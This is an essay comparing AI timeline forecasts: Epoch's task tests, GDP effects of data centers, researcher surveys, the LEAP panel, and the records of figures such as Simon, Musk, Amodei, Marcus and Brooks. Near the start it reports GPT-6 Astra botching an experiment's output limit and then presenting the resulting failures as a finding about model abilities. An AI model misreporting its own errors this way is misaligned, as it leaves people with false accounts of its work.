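In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

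Some of the mistakes show why a score of 65% isn't two-thirds of the way to automation. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who had to check for errors like this might save little time by delegating the experiment.

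The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. That gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about benchmarks, since an employer who relied on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful.

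The finding that no model passed any task is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, models will always fail the ones that remain. The best average score also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, which is fast progress if the rounds are comparable.

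### AI in the economic statistics

Erdil and Barnett treated several consecutive years of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) above 5% as a sign that AI had transformed the economy. Nothing like that has happened. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the boom in data centers. He found that building them had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the rise in the stock market. Spread over the two years or so since the boom began, the larger figure adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

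The effect on GDP is small because companies import most of the equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that. Economists who treat imports differently get very different results. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates of AI investment's share of American growth in 2025 ranging from 92% to roughly zero.

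These figures measure what companies spend on AI, not the work AI does. Building data centers raises GDP even if they never do anything useful. Productivity, or how much workers produce per hour, is the better test of Erdil's view. Furman believes AI has begun to raise it slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large", and he left them out of his estimate. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, also found small effects and attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

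Small effects are to be expected at this level of use. If people used AI for 5% of their working hours and did that work 25% faster, they would save about 1% of their working time. If they used the same AI for half their hours, they would save ten times as much. Weak productivity growth is therefore good evidence that AI has spread slowly, but poor evidence about what AI can do or how close a company is to automating its research.

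Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but it is still small next to the investment. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*, the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and estimated that it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending. Reaching that level would take about three years if revenue doubled every year, or 13 to 16 months if it grew 5.5-fold a year, as the leading companies' revenue has in 2026. A long delay in getting there could cut off the money for new chips, which would slow AI's progress as well as its adoption.

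### Findings that would count against each view

Erdil has already treated fast progress in mathematics and revenue as evidence that his previous dates were too late. His main remaining reason for caution was AI's weak agency, so a clear trend of improvement in everyday planning should lead him to bring his forecast forward again. In the November 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo said that within four years AI would probably be able to stand in for the engineers he needed to run his experiments. He understood Erdil to think that this probably would not happen within fifteen years. If AI can do this by the end of 2027, Erdil's forecast will have been more than a decade too late on a kind of work that matters for AI research.

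Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they object to people moving toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, since one product should not change anyone's mind about AI's whole trajectory. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't count against their view. The guide acknowledges that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. But their claim about research can be tested, and the people running those experiments want collaborators who disagree with them. Agents that reliably completed open-ended research projects would be strong evidence against that claim. Evidence against their forecast that AI will spread slowly would have to come from outside AI companies, for example from several years of rapid productivity growth or from hospitals reorganizing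 around AI within a few years of getting it.

Kokotajlo's forecast concerns what happens inside a few companies, so weak GDP growth in 2027 would not count against it. It would count against his forecast if those companies still depended on human engineers, especially after April 2030, since he gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) would exist by then. When a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task, but he expected it to succeed by the end of the decade. If scores on tasks like these stopped rising while benchmark scores kept climbing, that would provide evidence for Erdil's view well before 2030.

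## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Large surveys of AI researchers and skilled forecasters usually give later dates for general AI than Kokotajlo and Erdil do. Unlike most AI researchers, Kokotajlo and Erdil have each spent years thinking about the question. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large forecasting panel gave 2050 as the date for AI that outperforms skilled professionals at non-physical work, assuming such AI arrives this century. Both dates are later than Erdil's 2040, although he is one of the more cautious voices in the public debate.

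### How group forecasts work

A survey usually collects answers from many people once, while a panel's organizers question the same people repeatedly and can see who has changed their mind. Forecasting sites and prediction markets let anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time.

Surveys and forecasting panels both combine individual answers into one forecast. AI Impacts, the research project behind the best-known surveys of AI researchers, asks each person for three points, such as the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It fits a curve to each person's points, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the pair's even-odds date, though neither researcher thinks the chance is close to 50%.

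A single date for the group also hides the people who agree with Kokotajlo. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers to the 2023 survey. Among researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the median answer was 20 years away. About one in seven said seven years or less (by 2030), and about one in seven said 50 years or more. The best-known people forecasting early dates are at one end of this range, so their dates would differ from the median even if many researchers agreed with them. People with striking dates probably also attract more attention than people who expect AGI in 2045.

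### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the largest that AI Impacts has run. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 took part. The team asked about general AI in two ways and randomly assigned participants to the questions.

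| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the milestone | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| Definition | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| What to ignore | Work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury | The same |
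| What counts | Whether it is feasible, even if nobody adopts it | The same |
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The two milestones are nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Yet the forecast dates for a 50% chance of each are 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

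Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about surgery may have brought to mind specific obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about all occupations without first asking about individual jobs.

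Wording affected the answers in another way. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a certain number of years. The first group put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group put the same chance on 34 years. The raw answers also differed. People who named a year typically put a 50% chance at 20 years, but people who gave a probability for 20 years typically said 30%.

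Effects this large suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast before the survey. They also make 2047 a poor summary on its own, yet Adamczewski finds that people report the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. When he combines both questions, the typical researcher gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is unsure that this is the best way to combine the answers, so 2073 is not obviously a better forecast than 2047. His figures are more useful for showing how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

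### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

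| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, with most of the drop between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for automating occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier over the next two surveys. Small changes in opinion can produce such swings because the combined forecast for occupations rises so slowly that a few extra points of probability greatly change the date when it reaches 50%. Both forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, and this shared direction is better evidence of a real change than the size of either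 move.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts collected from a panel of experts and superforecasters between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives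 by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047.

Without the condition, these answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts give AGI even odds of arriving by about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other.

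The question also asked panelists to estimate when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the institute for asking panelists what other panelists will say, though it acknowledges that researchers often use such questions to encourage honest answers. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of decades, but both are reasons not to read much into the three years between 2047 and 2050.

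The institute reported no earlier AGI date for comparison, but it did repeat a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach the top of the scale, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland's AGI dates barely changed over the same nine months, because they pushed the dates back in the autumn and brought them forward again in the spring.

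Panelists also disagree among themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than company leaders predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

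### Metaculus and prediction markets

Groups whose members can update their forecasts at any time tend to give earlier dates than large surveys do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power both centered on the 2030s early that year. The latest large survey available when it was written was the one that gave 2047.

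Metaculus is the best-known site for such forecasts. Its long-running question on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The system also has to score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. An AI that had replaced every researcher at Anthropic might still fail to assemble the car, so a date from this question shouldn't be read as a date for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The forecasters are also self-selected, and people who expect nothing from AI for fifty years have little reason to visit the site and keep a forecast up to date.

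### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its employees' expectations for AI with those of the American public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the company polled 1,334 of its staff in August, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults the same month. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by then, while American workers said 28% of theirs. The public's view may be changing quickly, since the share expecting AI to be capable of such a discovery rose to 44% in a second poll in September.

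A Nobel-level discovery is a different milestone from general AI, but the staff also answered a question closer to Kokotajlo's concerns. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports their median answer that, by the end of 2030, AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model. This is compatible with a SAR arriving in 2027, or after 2030 if the last 5% of the work delays the rest.

Anthropic employees and the American public disagreed much less about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, while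 no more than 2% of employees did.

Anthropic's researchers used the public's answers to calculate the economic growth people expected in 2030, and the median was 5.4%. Sustained growth at that rate would pass Erdil and Barnett's threshold for a transformed economy, which is hard to reconcile with workers' expectation that AI will do 28% of their jobs. The employees' answers implied growth of 17.1%, enough to double the economy in under four and a half years.

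### Why the groups name later dates

The age of the survey answers does not fully explain why they differ from individuals' forecasts. AI Impacts published its latest results 21 months after collecting them, and LEAP's answers predate METR's report on Anthropic by half a year, but the groups and the individuals already disagreed when their answers were equally recent. Around the start of 2025, within weeks of the AI Impacts survey, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2032, ten to fifteen years before the surveyed researchers' 2042. In April 2026 their medians were around mid-2029 and mid-2033, while LEAP's experts chose 2050.

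The first gap is partly due to a difference in milestones, since "every task" includes physical work and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) does not. That explanation doesn't apply to LEAP, which asked only about non-physical work and required a lower level of skill.

The staleness has mattered more since the spring, because Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates much earlier. A small poll suggests some researchers have too. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in October, 22% of 103 researchers said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small to show how far opinion in the field has moved. In addition, 52% of the same researchers thought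 AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

There is evidence that lack of time makes forecasts unreliable, but no clear evidence that it makes the forecast dates later. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the whole survey takes about a quarter of an hour. That leaves little time for any one forecast, which is consistent with the large effects of question wording. Other groups have put in far more work. LEAP's panelists had written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts by the end of 2025, and the 169 people in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, spent four months on theirs. If haste made people name later dates, LEAP's panelists should name earlier dates than AI Impacts' respondents, but they name later ones, even for a milestone that sounds easier.

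Forecasts clearly depend on who is asked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting specialists in METR's 2025 study gave a median chance of 20% to a threefold acceleration in AI progress, while superforecasters gave it 8%. AI Impacts thinks its own sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it uses to choose whom to invite.

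Who replies to the invitation seems to matter less. AI Impacts describes the topic vaguely in its invitations, pays people to take part and has compared those who answered with those who didn't. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected general AI sooner and were 84% as likely as average to respond, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The response rate was 10% to 15%, so respondents could still differ from non-respondents in ways nobody has measured.

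Researchers also expect automating AI research to have smaller effects than Kokotajlo does. In 2023 the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly right, but only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of machines that can do every task. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion as a natural result of automated AI research, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would be. Late survey dates may therefore reflect doubts about how fast AI would improve, which Erdil shares.

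Self-selection probably explains some of the individuals' early dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who warn about extreme risks as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Lifland thinks being around such people helped shorten his own timeline, but nobody has measured the size of this effect. Self-selection can't easily explain why the same people changed their dates in both directions during 2025 and 2026, or why, as Mother Jones reports, some skeptical observers have become less skeptical.

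Anthropic's survey comes closest to testing whether inside information explains its staff's optimism. Anthropic's staff often use unreleased models, so if that experience made them optimistic, they should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does, but on complex tasks they mostly don't. TecnoAndroid concludes that the two groups disagree about how quickly AI will improve from here. But employees may have inside information unrelated to current models, such as how the next training run is going, and outsiders can't check this from METR's redacted report.

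Using AI accounts for part of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who have never tried it. At Anthropic the share was 96%. Part of this link may exist because people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to use it.

Anthropic's employees also gain if investors and customers believe in rapid progress, and neither poll can separate this motive from sincere belief. The financial motive doesn't explain the forecasts of outsiders such as Kokotajlo, however, and people with money at stake haven't been the worst forecasters lately. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, while superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

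## Dated predictions by founders, company leaders and sceptics

Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic covers 18 months. Public predictions about general AI go back to the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Such a prediction is wrong if the event still hasn't happened, late if it happened after the deadline, and undecidable if the wording doesn't make clear what would count.

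### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made their best-known predictions in a 1957 talk. Simon delivered it, and Conversable Economist (2020) describes both men as co-authors. Simon said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", without giving a date. He also predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, according to AGIRecord, an online list of failed AI forecasts. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after that deadline.

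In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such quotations to their sources and thinks people exaggerate this one. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

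That context changes less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at digging, an employer with few machines may still leave the digging to people. Simon was limiting what he expected employers to automate, not what he thought machines could do. He was wrong, because machines could not do all human work in 1980 and still can't.

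Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016, but because he wrote "may", no outcome could prove the claim wrong. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997.

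The least reliable quotation attributed to Minsky comes from *Life* magazine, which in 1970 reported him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated the abilities of a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981.

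Many of their colleagues were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. About six in ten therefore predicted it too early, but most of them were off by much less than Simon. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1959, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

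### Is AI always 20 years away?

An old joke holds that AI is always about 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this against 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, then subtracted the year of the prediction to find how many years away the forecaster expected human-level AI to be.

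Of 62 predictions labeled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labeled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data didn't support a rival joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column the two had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who made them.

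| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but people who work on general AI predict much earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect it soon choose to work on it. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

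Many people may have the same good reason to expect general AI in about 20 years, so a cluster of such predictions isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes suspicious when people keep predicting a 20-year wait for decades. AI Impacts treats the similarity of old and newer predictions as weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events.

Surveyed researchers' expected wait for general AI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, to 18 years. That is close to the wait in the joke, but in the joke the wait never shrinks. Kokotajlo's expected wait has shrunk from about 50 years to about one.

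Armstrong and Sotala also separated work that needs only effort and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was found last month with AI's help. Marcus and Kokotajlo still disagree about which kind of work general AI requires.

### Musk's moving date

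Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, made a fairly cautious forecast in June 2017. A survey had put AI that can do every task at about 2060, and he replied in a post that it was "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040" (reproduced in Fortune, 2022). He has since predicted much earlier dates.

| Stated | Claim | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI that can do every task | 2030–2040 | Not yet due |
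| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | By 2025 | Wrong |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than all people working together with computers | About 2029 | Not yet due |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Wrong |
| 2025 | AGI | 2026 | Less than a month left |
| Early 2026 | "we have entered the Singularity" | Already | Undecidable |

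AGIRecord quotes the 2020 claim from a New York Times interview, and Quartz reported the 2029 one. When xAI was raising tens of billions of dollars, Gizmodo noted that the predicted date had moved from 2025 to 2026 and that the prospect of AGI helps attract investment.

Electrek (2026) writes that Musk's claims about AI breakthroughs have been wrong every time. That is too harsh on his 2017 forecast, which looks better than the survey he was responding to, because researchers' median forecast has since moved close to his range. Three of the failed predictions also had nearly the same deadline. They are closer to one miss than to three, because AGI arriving by the end of 2025 would have made all of them roughly right.

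His record on self-driving cars is further independent evidence that he predicts dates too early. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes his promises of a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020. These consistently early dates are a good reason to expect his next one to be too early as well. The list includes only failures, so it can't show how often he or anyone else is right.

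Musk's missed predictions are also poor evidence that general AI is far away, since a forecast can miss its date and still be close. According to Telling the Future, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman machine intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but if such AI arrived in 2030, Vinge would have been seven years too early, and closer than anyone who had predicted 2060.

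A year without general AI should move a careful forecast only a little, though anyone who had been sure it would arrive that year would need a new forecast. For example, someone might give it a 4% chance of arriving in 2026, 46% from 2027 to 2031 and 5% in 2032, which puts their median at the end of 2031. If it doesn't arrive in 2026 and they learn nothing else, their median moves to about May 2032.

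### Amodei and Altman

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that specific abilities are very hard to predict, like the weather on a particular day. He also said that a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation, and that this "could happen in two or three years". The later end of that range is August 2026.

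Amodei's prediction was about conversation rather than AGI, and it was probably right. Patel considers it basically accurate. But Amodei didn't specify who would judge the conversation or how hard they would try to catch the model out, and passing as educated for an hour is much easier than doing an educated person's job. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years.

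Amodei's prediction about programming was easier to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Most companies use AI less, so the industry as a whole was probably further behind. The prediction missed its deadline but will come true late if the share keeps rising. His larger claim is still open. In 2025 he said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Because he was almost certain about the 2030 date, being wrong about it would count heavily against him.

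In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that AI agents "may" start doing jobs that year and "materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) scores this prediction four out of ten and calls it early, citing a Gartner finding that 74% of companies struggled to take AI beyond trials. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, found no agents for other kinds of work that matched those for coding. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

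Altman's sentence can't be wrong, because it is only a claim that something "may" happen. If we read it as a forecast that it probably would, it came true later than he predicted for programming and still hasn't come true for most firms. OpenAI is an exception, because its researchers said they would rather do without a large part of their team for a time than lose their coding agents.

### Marcus's scorecards

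Marcus publishes predictions every year and scores them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he says his seven main predictions for 2024 were almost exactly right, with a possible qualification for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. A critic he had asked to review the list gave it 3.25 out of 7, but said 4 or even 5 would be defensible.

| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's score | Reason |
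|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20, judging by training computation |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | They happened |
| Very little protection from competitors | 0.8 | The leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | None appeared |
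| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies rushed to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Nvidia earned enormous profits |

Marcus called the review uncharitable because he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when many people thought it was imminent, and it didn't appear. His objection is reasonable, since in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving within the year at 76%. But he had also predicted no massive advance, and one arrived under another name, so half credit seems fairer than full credit or none. On adoption, the critic counted companies trying to use AI, while Marcus counted those that had moved beyond trials.

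Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In several of them, he predicted that a known weakness, such as hallucinations or faulty reasoning, would last another year. Few people expected otherwise, so these raised his score without showing much foresight. His forecast of no AGI in 2025 is better evidence of foresight because it contradicted Musk.

Marcus has a weaker record on predicting investment and valuations. He doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round, and admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested that valuations might start to fall in 2025, and later that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. In November 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". Like Musk's dates for AGI, his dates for a crash have tended to be too early.

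In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) tried to score everything Marcus has written, using Claude and ChatGPT to extract and judge 2,218 claims. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. But no person checked the verdicts, and in a discussion reproduced on frontpage the dataset's creator conceded that having language models judge claims about language models is circular. Counting correct claims would also reward Marcus if, as one commenter objected, he attaches safe claims about errors to grand ones about collapse that nobody can test.

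A bet avoids some of these arguments because both sides agree on the test beforehand, though someone still has to decide whether a system has passed it. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about which of a list of difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025, and says that none did and perhaps none managed any.

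Marcus also predicted at the end of 2025 that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues publicly gave TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a disagreement that makes Marcus's forecast one of his most informative.

### "No earlier than"

Some sceptics' evidence has become outdated before their forecasts could be tested. An essay from spring 2025 predicted that AGI would be neither here nor imminent on January 1, 2030. The first reason it gave was that leading models did terribly on the second version of Chollet's puzzles. Within about a year AI had nearly solved them, so that reason no longer supports the forecast, though the forecast could still come true.

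Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, has tracked his predictions more carefully than most optimists. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they held up well but were a little too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

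Many of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks acknowledges this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he writes that he now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic but expects to mark them as "not wrong".

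He also has to decide what counts as fulfilling a prediction. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He could have excluded Waymo's cars because they sometimes need remote human help, but he included them and still expects to be right. In other cases, he counts his prediction as correct when a product looks like the one he doubted but relies on hidden human help. That is reasonable if the original promise was full autonomy, but it means he judges the exceptions to his own forecasts.

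His remaining predictions could prove wrong if general AI arrives soon. He expects no AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

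## How forecasts of measurable progress have fared

Brooks's forecast about a robot as attentive as a dog may not resolve until 2048. Forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue resolve within a year or two and usually contain a number that anyone can check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on long-range questions. Several such contests already have results, and in most of them forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

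### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They assigned probabilities to the possible scores, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

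| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
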